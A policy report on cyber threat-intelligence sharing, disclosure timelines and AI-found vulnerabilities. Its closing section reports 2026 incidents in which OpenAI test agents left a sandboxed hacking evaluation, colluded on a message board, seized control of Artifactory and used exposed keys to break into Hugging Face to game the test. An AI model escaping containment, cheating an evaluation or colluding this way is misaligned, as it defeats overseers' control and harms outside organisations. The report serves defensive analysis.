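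The recovery is smaller than it looks. The 2024 total adds the public collection (4.96 million) to the federal one (5.32 million), and the platform put more than 4 million indicators into each. If most of these were duplicates, the number of distinct indicators was closer to 5 million. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million the year before. The 2020 peak is also doubtful, because DHS OIG's earlier audit, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), could not validate the agency's figures for 2020.

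How the platform contributes matters more for pooling than how much it contributes. It passes on data that its customers supply, so nobody has to decide whether to send each report. Antivirus clouds work similarly. But the auditors warned that relying on so few contributors makes the programme vulnerable if one leaves, as happened in 2022.

The volume of data was large, but the participants whom the auditors interviewed for the 2022 report said most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. This is partly because some indicators come from classified sources, so analysts can release a suspicious address but not the reason it is suspicious. CISA has since added a confidence score to each indicator so that recipients can filter out the low-scoring ones.

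The auditors were more positive about speed. They checked 34 unclassified indicators from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared all of them in good time. However, they did not report how long an attack had been under way before its indicator appeared, so their finding is of little use for estimating alert latency.

They also asked 135 participants for their opinion of AIS. Ten replied, all private organisations, and described it as useful and effective. None of the 25 federal bodies answered. People who value a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so the ten may not be typical.

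AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. That is close to the price of the cheaper commercial intelligence services. ISACs and some commercial products also pass AIS data to organisations that have never joined, so the cost per recipient is lower and the participant count understates how many organisations receive the data.

CISA officials gave the auditors several reasons why federal bodies contribute so little:

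- Many security products do not support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, the standards that AIS uses.
- Some agencies will share with other agencies but not with the public collection, and others may share only within their own sector, for which AIS has no separate collection.
- Preparing internal findings for outsiders takes staff time that some agencies don't want to spend.
- Some believe they have nothing to add that others would not already know.

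Recipients said they could cope with the volume but struggled to pick out the indicators that concerned their own sector. A hospital whose firewall can hold only a limited number of entries, for example, does not want to fill it with indicators of threats to power stations.

CISA told the auditors that it had no near-term plan to close AIS, even if the law behind it expired, and promised to finish assessing AIS's costs and benefits by 30 June 2026. It also planned to connect AIS to a broader platform that would carry commercial feeds. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described AIS as a working service that mainly distributes government indicators, but by 2024 most of the data came from one company instead of the government.

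### ISACs and the loss of federal money

ISACs offer the sector focus that AIS lacks. A hospital that joins its sector's ISAC receives warnings about medical systems, often from people its staff have met. Among the larger ISACs, the one for financial services has roughly 5,000 member firms, and the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, had more than 18,000 members in 2025.

Membership figures do not show who contributes. A town with a single IT employee has little time to investigate an attack and write it up, so it will mostly read what others send. The Multi-State ISAC partly solved this by placing sensors on some members' networks and having its own analysts watch the alerts, so a town with a sensor could contribute detections without anyone there writing a report.

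The US federal government paid for much of the Multi-State ISAC's work until 2025. In March of that year, CISA cut about $10 million from its support for the Multi-State ISAC and a sister centre for elections, and on 30 September it ended its funding agreement. The non-profit that runs the Multi-State ISAC then began charging for membership. Small governments that cannot afford the fee stop receiving warnings, and the remaining members no longer benefit from threat data from those governments' networks. An attacker could then test a new method on a small town with less risk of alerting anyone else.

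CISA also sent fewer public alerts in the same period, according to Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association through which companies share threat intelligence. He attributed the drop to cuts in staff and money (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Private groups have continued to form. Telecommunications companies founded an ISAC in May 2026, and the federal government plans one for AI. New ISACs help their members share intelligence better, but they do little for organisations too small to join.

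### Why each member does better by staying silent

Suppose that hospitals A and B have each detected a different attack. A report from one would save the other 6 units of damage. Sending it costs 2, for staff time, legal review and the risk of embarrassment. The table gives the net result for each hospital:

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −2, B: 6 |
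| **A stays silent** | A: 6, B: 0 − 2 = −2 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If defender B reports, defender A gets 6 by staying silent and 4 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 2 by reporting. A therefore gets 2 more by staying silent whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 4 if both reported.

Adding more hospitals increases the waste but doesn't change a hospital's choice about whether to send a report. With sixty others in the group, one report would prevent 360 units of damage at a cost of 2, but the sender would receive none of the benefit.

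*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a model in which firms that share information can reach the same level of security for less money. Without a further incentive, though, each firm in the model tries to benefit from the others' spending while withholding its own information, and firms invest too little in security overall.

In their model, each firm also spends less on its own security when firms share. Security can still improve, because each firm benefits from what the others learn, but it can also get worse, depending on how effective the spending is. If firms made these cuts in detection, the pool would have fewer detectors. In the worm model, halving the number of detectors doubles the infections at the time of the alert, so a network could lose some of what it gained from faster warnings.

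Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, which adds competition for customers. In their model, a firm that shares more also has reason to invest more in security, and vice versa. They found that sharing is worth most in highly competitive industries and to larger firms. Both models are theoretical, and which applies to detection would depend on whether shared warnings replace a firm's own monitoring or make it more productive. For example, a hospital can use a shared behavioural rule only if it still collects the logs that the rule searches.

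The payoff table helps explain why legal protection and a free service did not lead many organisations to share reports through AIS. If these measures cut the sender's loss from reporting from 2 to 1, the sender would still be better off by 1 staying silent. To change the decision in a single exchange, reporting has to bring the sender a benefit greater than that loss.

Organisations that share often get useful information back, which is one reason they do it. A hospital that describes an intrusion to its peers may hear from one that has already dealt with the same gang and knows what the gang does next. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is less suited to this kind of exchange because it removes the sender's name and delivers indicators to machines.

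### Club rules and reputation

Another way to get members to report is to exclude those who don't. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires each member to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence. The threat of exclusion works because members expect to exchange reports many times, and an excluded firm would lose access to all future reports.

Let b be the value of a report to its recipient, c its cost to the sender, and δ the chance that the exchange continues to another round. A hospital that always reports can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). If it stays silent and the other hospital notices at once, it gets b this time and nothing afterwards. Reporting is the better choice when

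δ ≥ c/b

With the numbers above, an exchange only needs a one-in-three chance of continuing each time.

In practice, it is hard to notice that somebody has withheld a report. A hospital that says nothing may have seen nothing. If the others detect a withheld report with probability v, and expel the hospital when they do, the condition becomes

v ≥ c(1 − δ) / ((b − c)δ)

Members need to notice only about 6% of withheld reports when the exchange has a 90% chance of continuing, but half of them when the chance is 50%. Long-standing groups whose members know each other well can therefore manage with little supervision, while large, loose networks of strangers need more.

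Programmes can enforce a minimum contribution more easily than honesty about what members have seen, but a minimum rewards quantity. A member can meet it with thousands of outdated addresses and keep its best discovery to itself. If members know who sent each report, they can judge the quality of each other's contributions, and those known for useful reports may receive better ones in return.

These incentives are weakest when a warning is most urgent. If an attack threatens to disable many members within hours, they have less reason to consider future exchanges, and their staff will be busy saving their own systems. Members would do better to agree in advance to send certain alerts automatically, as the AIS platform's customers have done.

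### Anonymous and encrypted sharing

Anonymity makes reporting easier by removing the embarrassment. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) hides the source of each indicator from other participants. But members cannot reward a good contributor or exclude one who shares nothing if they don't know who sends what. An operator who knows the identities could privately track each member's contributions, provided that members trust the operator.

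Encryption can reduce the need for trust further. Suppose two hospitals want to find out whether the same attacker has struck both, without showing each other their lists of suspicious addresses. Exchanging ordinary fingerprints of the addresses would not protect them. There are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type, so either hospital could compute the fingerprint of every one and look up the answers. A method known as private set intersection avoids this:

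1. Both hospitals use the same public formula to turn each address x into a number h(x). Hospital A chooses a secret number s, and B chooses a secret number t.
2. A raises each of its numbers to the power s and sends B the results, h(x)^s. They do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, which makes it impractical to work backwards to h(x).
3. B raises what it receives to the power t and returns the results, h(x)^(st), in the same order. It also sends A its own numbers in the form h(y)^t.
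4. A raises B's numbers to the power s, which gives h(y)^(ts). Since st equals ts, a number appears in both lists only when the two hospitals hold the same address.

Hospital A learns which of its addresses hospital B also has, and how many others B holds, but not what those others are. B learns only how many addresses A holds. A match would be good evidence that a doubtful address belongs to a wider campaign, and the hospitals could then decide to talk.

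This can confirm a suspicion, but it cannot warn B about an address B has never seen, which is the information B most needs after a first attack on A. It would also find few matches if the hospitals' lists overlapped as little as commercial feeds do, and none if the attacker used a new address for every victim.

### Making reports compulsory

Governments can also fine organisations that don't report incidents. If regulators discover a fraction v of unreported incidents, a fine of F makes reporting worthwhile when v × F is greater than c, the cost of reporting. If reporting costs 2 and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine has to exceed 40.

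The United States passed such a law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but it has yet to take effect for companies. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CISA estimated that the 2024 draft would apply to about 316,000 organisations, and many commenters wanted it to cover fewer and require less of them.

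Once in force, the rule would give an organisation 72 hours to report an incident after it reasonably believes that one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The European Union's NIS2 directive, which it adopted in 2022, is stricter. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health. They must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident;
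- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within a month of that notification.

The most important organisations face maximum fines of at least €10 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover if that is more. The directive also addresses two of the reasons organisations stay silent. Notifying the authorities does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, and the directive requires the authorities to reply within 24 hours where possible, so the sender may get some help in return.

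EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to show that they had fully done so. An organisation's duties therefore depended on where it was based.

Even a 24-hour reporting deadline is slow against an attack that doubles daily. The 24 hours also start only when the victim knows about the incident, which typically took two weeks in Mandiant's cases, and the authorities then need time to warn others. The Congressional Research Service notes that CIRCIA provides for occasional one-way reports from industry to government, while CISA 2015 supports continual exchange among all participants. Compulsory reporting should give governments a much fuller picture of past attacks, but on its own it would be too slow to stop a fast attack.

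Both laws also focus on incidents that cause serious harm. A hospital that blocks an unfamiliar attack usually has no duty to tell anyone, even though its report might be the earliest and most useful warning others could get. NIS2 lets organisations report such near misses voluntarily, so the original incentive problem returns.

CISA has at least improved the information it asks for. In November 2026 it introduced a reporting form that uses MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe an intruder's actions, which it hopes will help it recognise when apparently separate incidents belong to one campaign.

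### When the legal protection lapsed

CISA 2015 makes sharing less risky for companies. It protects them from certain lawsuits over the information they share and from antitrust claims when they share it with competitors. It also exempts that information from public disclosure laws. Before sharing, companies must remove personal details that have nothing to do with the threat.

Congress passed the cyber information-sharing law with a ten-year term and has since let it lapse twice. The gaps ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which bases the dates on CISA's guidance. Companies could still share during these periods, but the law's protections did not cover new activity. If these protections are essential, sharing should have fallen sharply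 during the gaps.

Looking back in October 2026 on a year of lapses and short extensions, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share and others from sharing more. The Congressional Research Service had warned that a longer lapse might cause both exchanges between companies and the market for some security services to collapse.

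The repeated exchange described above could produce the pattern that Daniel reported. Suppose that losing legal protection doubles what a member loses by making a report, from 2 to 4. In an established group with a 90% chance of continuing, members now have to notice 22% of withheld reports instead of 6%, which a close group might manage. In a new group with a 50% chance of continuing, no amount of supervision is enough, because a member gains more by taking one report and leaving. Old relationships could therefore survive the change even though new ones fail to form.

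The first lapse was a poor test of how much the protections matter, however. It coincided exactly with a federal government shutdown and began the day after CISA's funding for the Multi-State ISAC ended, so any of the three could have caused a fall in sharing. It was also short. A senator introduced a bill during the shutdown to restore the protections retroactively, and lawyers may have advised their clients to keep sharing in the hope that Congress would cover the gap. Daniel's members had also already committed to sharing, and a hospital with a cautious legal department might have behaved differently.

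Counts of what companies shared before, during and after the lapse would be better evidence. The inspector general's figures stop at the end of 2024, and CISA 2015 as first enacted required no audits after September 2025.

Industry groups believe the protections matter a great deal. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 of them asked Congress in November 2026 for a ten-year renewal of the law. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that defenders need legal certainty to share quickly enough. Their members benefit from protection against lawsuits whether or not it increases sharing, so the groups' support is weak evidence that it does.

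### The law in December 2026

On 8 December 2026, three days before CISA 2015 was due to expire, the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would briefly extend the law and fund the government until 19 March 2027. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, described the bill as bipartisan. As of that date, Congress had not passed it.

Members of both parties and the Trump administration support a longer renewal. The House included a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate's version had none. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has refused to agree unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection concerns the past conduct of CISA, the agency, and has little to do with indicators. Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, and Maggie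 Hassan, who co-sponsored a bill for a ten-year extension, is likely to replace him as chair.

Congress may also have to decide what the law covers. The law's definitions do not mention AI, or the devices that connect one network to another, such as home routers, which attackers have targeted. Daniel thinks a good lawyer could fit much of what AI requires into the existing wording, but he would like Congress to renew the law for a few years and update it in that time. Experts consulted for GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, said insufficient data sharing was one of the main challenges for defenders who use AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, they also said uncertainty about liability was a major reason organisations hesitate to share information about AI tools.

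### ANCHOR-CI and the dispute over liability

Some of the most useful information, such as suspicions, unrepaired weaknesses and emergency plans, never takes the form of an indicator, so companies and officials need to discuss it. For years they did this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had a working group on threat sharing. The Trump administration abolished the framework in 2025, and experts and infrastructure operators protested, as Geller (2026) noted in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*. CISA established a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in the summer of 2026. It is meant to widen information sharing and help government and industry coordinate more closely, according to Edwards (2026) in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*.

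The dispute over liability is about what companies risk by speaking openly there. The old council was exempt from a law that generally requires federal advisory bodies to meet in public and release their records. Such an exemption keeps discussions private but does not by itself stop a court or regulator from using what a company said. CISA 2015 offers stronger protection, though only while it is in force and only for the kinds of information it defines. A technical description of a flaw probably qualifies, but an executive's admission that the company put off repairing it for a year may not.

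Companies therefore have reason to want explicit protection for what they tell the council. Without it, their lawyers may advise them to say little, and the council would not hear about the early doubts and half-understood incidents that could reveal a new kind of attack. But broad protection could help a negligent company avoid paying the people it harmed, or give competitors cover to coordinate on matters other than security. One compromise would protect the act of sharing but leave the company liable for the underlying failure if the injured party can prove it from other evidence.

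In a memo on 7 December 2026, the White House told regulators to review their policies and find lawful ways to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Stan (2026) reported in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that agencies have a year to do this and that the memo aims to reduce companies' liability. Regulators can promise leniency in their own cases, but protection from private lawsuits generally has to come from Congress.

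## How fast vulnerability disclosure reaches defenders

Victims often have reasons to keep quiet about an attack, but a software flaw can become known without any victim. The program's maker can then release a fix that protects everyone who installs it.

### From a private report to an installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a program that the sixty hospitals use to store X-ray images. It normally goes through these stages before the hospitals are safe from it:

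1. The researcher tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, for publishing the details. This is coordinated disclosure.
2. The maker writes a fix, which can take hours or many months. Anthropic (2026), which reports flaws in open-source software in large numbers, knew of fixes for only 12% of them by November 2026.
3. An authorised body, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a CVE number. It can reserve numbers in advance, so this need not cause any delay.
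4. The maker releases the fix with a public notice. A finished fix may have to wait for the next scheduled release. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, found a median wait of 19 days for fixes to the Firefox browser, and Microsoft releases most Windows fixes once a month.
5. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds a severity score and a list of affected products to its National Vulnerability Database. For flaws already on the government's list of exploited ones, it aims to do this within one business day, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* (2026).
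6. If attackers are using the flaw, CISA (the agency) adds it to that list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. For severe flaws in 2025 this took a median of 5 days from publication and a mean of 28.5, as Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) shows.
7. Each hospital installs the fix, which often takes longer than the three stages before it.

When attackers find a flaw first, the product's maker may learn of it only from an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if someone exploits it before a fix is publicly available.

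### Time to the first attack

Researchers time the gap between disclosure and attack in different ways, and their answers differ by months:

- Mandiant starts its clock when the maker releases a fix. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that attacks began before the fix came out.
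- The security company VulnCheck counts from the publication of the CVE entry to the earliest evidence of exploitation. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.
- Rapid7 counts from publication to CISA's listing and includes only severe, newly published flaws. Its median of 5 days in 2025 was down from 8.5 the year before.

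Mandiant's mean can be negative while VulnCheck's median is 80 days, partly because a few attacks long before a fix can pull a mean down sharply. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks down its 495 newly exploited flaws by age. Attackers had used 23% of them by the day the flaws were published, when almost nobody could have installed a fix. Another 30% were more than a year old, so victims had probably had plenty of time to fix most of those.

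All these figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small fraction of the total. The number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data was 1.4% of the number of new CVE entries in the same six months.

No single organisation sees most of the exploitation. Garrity found that 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw. CISA was first for only 19 of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the flaws against its decoy computers, but CISA had listed only 12 of those. This matters because NIST uses CISA's list to decide which flaws to describe first.

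### Time to install the fix

Under good conditions, most computers can have a fix within about a week. Xiao and colleagues give the example of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces them to restart on day 11.

Other systems take far longer to fix. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) draws on reports by the security company Edgescan, whose customers took about 48 to 76 days on average to repair serious flaws in web applications, with little improvement over the years. Repair times like these are normally measured from when a scan finds the flaw in a customer's system, so the flaw may have been public for longer. Medical devices and industrial controllers can take even longer, because their operators may have to wait for a maintenance window or for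 the manufacturer.

On 10 June, CISA (2026) directed US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws much faster than before and put off the rest. The directive uses four criteria: whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, how much control it would give them, and whether the system is exposed to the internet. According to CyberScoop, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Agencies had 180 days, until early December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines, which do not bind private hospitals.

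### The register and its backlog

Everyone in this chain relies on CVE numbers to know that they are talking about the same flaw. In April 2025 the system nearly lost its funding. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it under a US government contract, warned the CVE board on 15 April that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it that night for 11 months. Some board members announced a foundation to make the programme more independent, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. The numbering continued after the extension ended in March 2026. If it had stopped, makers could still have released fixes, but matching one company's warning with another's fix would have been much harder.

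NIST receives more flaws than it can describe in its database. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST described nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024.

In April 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database stopped trying to describe every reported flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to flaws in software that is critical or used by the federal government. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", although users can ask it to describe a particular flaw. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has supplied one.

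This triage seems sensible, given how few flaws attackers use. But a hospital's security scanner needs a list of affected products to identify which computers have a flaw. If NIST hasn't written one, the hospital depends on the product's maker or a commercial database for it. The system is slowest for flaws that nobody has yet seen an attacker use, and a misaligned AI could choose to exploit those.

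### A fix also tells attackers where to look

Users need to know that a fix exists, but publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and then attack anyone who has not updated. Coordinated disclosure reduces this danger by having the fix ready when the vulnerability is announced, but it does little to protect a hospital that takes two months to install the fix.

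Hospitals used to have some time to install a fix because turning it into an attack took scarce expertise. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI has shortened the time between a security fix and a working attack. They gave several models the fixes for 18 Firefox flaws, with no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built working attacks for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The corrected browser, by comparison, reached users weeks after the fix appeared in Firefox's public source code. The model was also tested on 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is secret. It produced eight attacks that gave full control of the computer,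 and each cost about $2,000. Anthropic's publicly available models, with their safeguards switched off, managed at most two attacks on Firefox and none on Windows.

The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using vendors' exploitability ratings to choose what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and gained full control through one rated unlikely.

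The Firefox and Windows results cover only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests used only the browser component that runs web pages' code, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the computer. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

So far, the effect is hard to see in counts of real attacks. Garrity found about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 that attackers had used within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Only Anthropic and selected partners had Mythos Preview during those months, so the lack of a surge is weak evidence about attackers with a model that capable. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

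### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) describes how an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

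The following month Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 that they considered high-severity or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

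OpenAI also has a programme to find flaws in critical software, and Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found that 21 major software organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos Preview announcement. Part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

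Far fewer flaws have been repaired than found. Anthropic publishes running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026) recorded the figures for May on its security mailing list:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

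Over those months, the number of reports grew more than six times as fast as the number of fixes. At the same pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, since maintainers will decide some flaws are not worth fixing and may have fixed others without Anthropic noticing.

Much of the delay comes before maintainers are told about a flaw. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic calls this human review the limiting step, and it has not yet had the capacity to report some of the confirmed flaws.

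Once a report arrives, the maintainers are the bottleneck. They had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports but fixed only 629 of the flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company's teams consider maintainers' existing workload when deciding whom to contact.

Some of that workload is unnecessary. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, only one of which was a genuine vulnerability. The 94% confirmation rate also includes already reported flaws and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity also could not reconcile some of Anthropic's totals. In September, the dashboard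 showed 421 fixed flaws, while the detailed ledger listed 202.

Anthropic has begun to bypass the outside reviewers for projects that ask for unreviewed reports, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). Maintainers get warnings sooner but have to weed out the false ones themselves. AI could also draft the repairs, though in the tests of automatic patching described earlier, experts found that many patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

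Flaws are now easy enough to find that attackers will not always need to wait for a disclosure notice. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter with no coding experience describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites. The search took six hours and used two free AI models.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

When several companies scan the same software, they often find the same flaws. The US government set up a coordination group, Gold Eagle, partly to reduce this duplication. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) launched it in July.

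The Treasury hosts the clearinghouse, with support from CISA and the defence department, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services, such as banks, hospitals and power networks. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, though officials did not name them.

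Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein explain that it takes in reports of flaws that AI has found, checks them, removes duplicates and ranks them by urgency. It then notifies software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. People who find flaws by traditional means still report them directly to VINCE.

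The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not say how many. Neither the White House nor the lawyers writing in September credited Gold Eagle with any particular fix. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the group could help organisations decide what to repair first.

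That would be useful, because duplicates are common. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many duplicated its own findings. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. But someone still has to write the fixes after duplicates are removed, and The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* points out that the launch announcement gave no sign that Gold Eagle can force a company to repair anything.

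A central clearinghouse for unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target, because intruders who broke into it could get flaws without having to find them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which intruders stole companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code that could help them discover new flaws.

### Closing a method to a misaligned AI

Disclosure has the most lasting effect of the kinds of sharing described so far. An AI that rewrites its malware for every target can evade a fingerprint, but it cannot use a flaw that its target has repaired. The repair works even if the hospital could not have recognised the attack.

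It takes effect slowly, though. In the earlier model of steady patching, if an attacker's reach doubles every T days and users take m days on average to install a fix, the attack still multiplies by about

2^(m/T)

after the fix comes out, as long as there are enough targets. With daily doubling and an average of 3 days, it grows 8-fold. With an average of 48 days, the lower end of the range for Edgescan's customers, it would run out of computers to infect. Against an attacker whose reach doubles only once a month, the same 48 days would allow it to grow about threefold. Patching at today's speed can therefore contain a patient attacker but not a fast one.

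The formula also covers only the time after a fix exists. If the AI has found the flaw itself, somebody must first notice an attack, work out which flaw it used and fix that flaw, while the number of victims keeps growing. A quick filter, like those Vigilante generated, could protect hospitals in the meantime if the attack exploits a kind of flaw that such filters can block.

Searching for flaws in advance avoids this delay, because nobody has to be attacked first. Google reports that it once discovered an attacker's method before the attacker could use it on a large scale, and believes this may have prevented the attack. In the earlier illustration with daily doubling and one-day alerts, an attacker with ten methods captured 97% of machines, and an attacker with five captured 47%. So repairs that removed half of an AI's methods before it attacked could save about half of the machines.

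Defenders could remove more of a misaligned AI's attack methods if they find more of the same flaws it does. Duplicate discoveries are encouraging because if AISLE and Anthropic can find the same OpenSSL flaw independently, a misaligned AI of similar ability may find it too, and repairing it would stop any such AI from using it. A more capable AI could know of flaws that no defender's model has found. Until maintainers catch up, it could also use some of the thousands of flaws that defenders have found but not repaired.

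Disclosure cannot help when an AI agent misuses a password or permission somebody gave it, because there is no flaw to report. A hospital can cancel the password, but that doesn't protect other hospitals.

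## What AI agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about detection and warning

In 2026, AI agents (models that can use software tools and work through many steps unsupervised) broke into real computer systems, though no one had told them to. They exploited software flaws and used passwords that people had left in public. The most serious cases happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, when the agents went outside the test to find a way to pass it. These are the closest real cases to a first strike by a misaligned AI, so it matters who noticed them, how soon, and who else heard about them.

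### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on 898 hacking tasks in an environment with no direct internet access. No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Many agents that were stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

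OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

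OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signs:

- On 20 April, an agent wrote an unexpected file to Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog that OpenAI used to supply the agents with software. This is the earliest such act in OpenAI's records.
- On 26 May, agents reached outside websites and wrote to Hugging Face using access keys that its users had exposed. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
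- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and told JFrog about the flaw the next day.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents were back on the internet within a day, by another route.

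OpenAI's staff had therefore seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in, but did not recognise how serious the activity was. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

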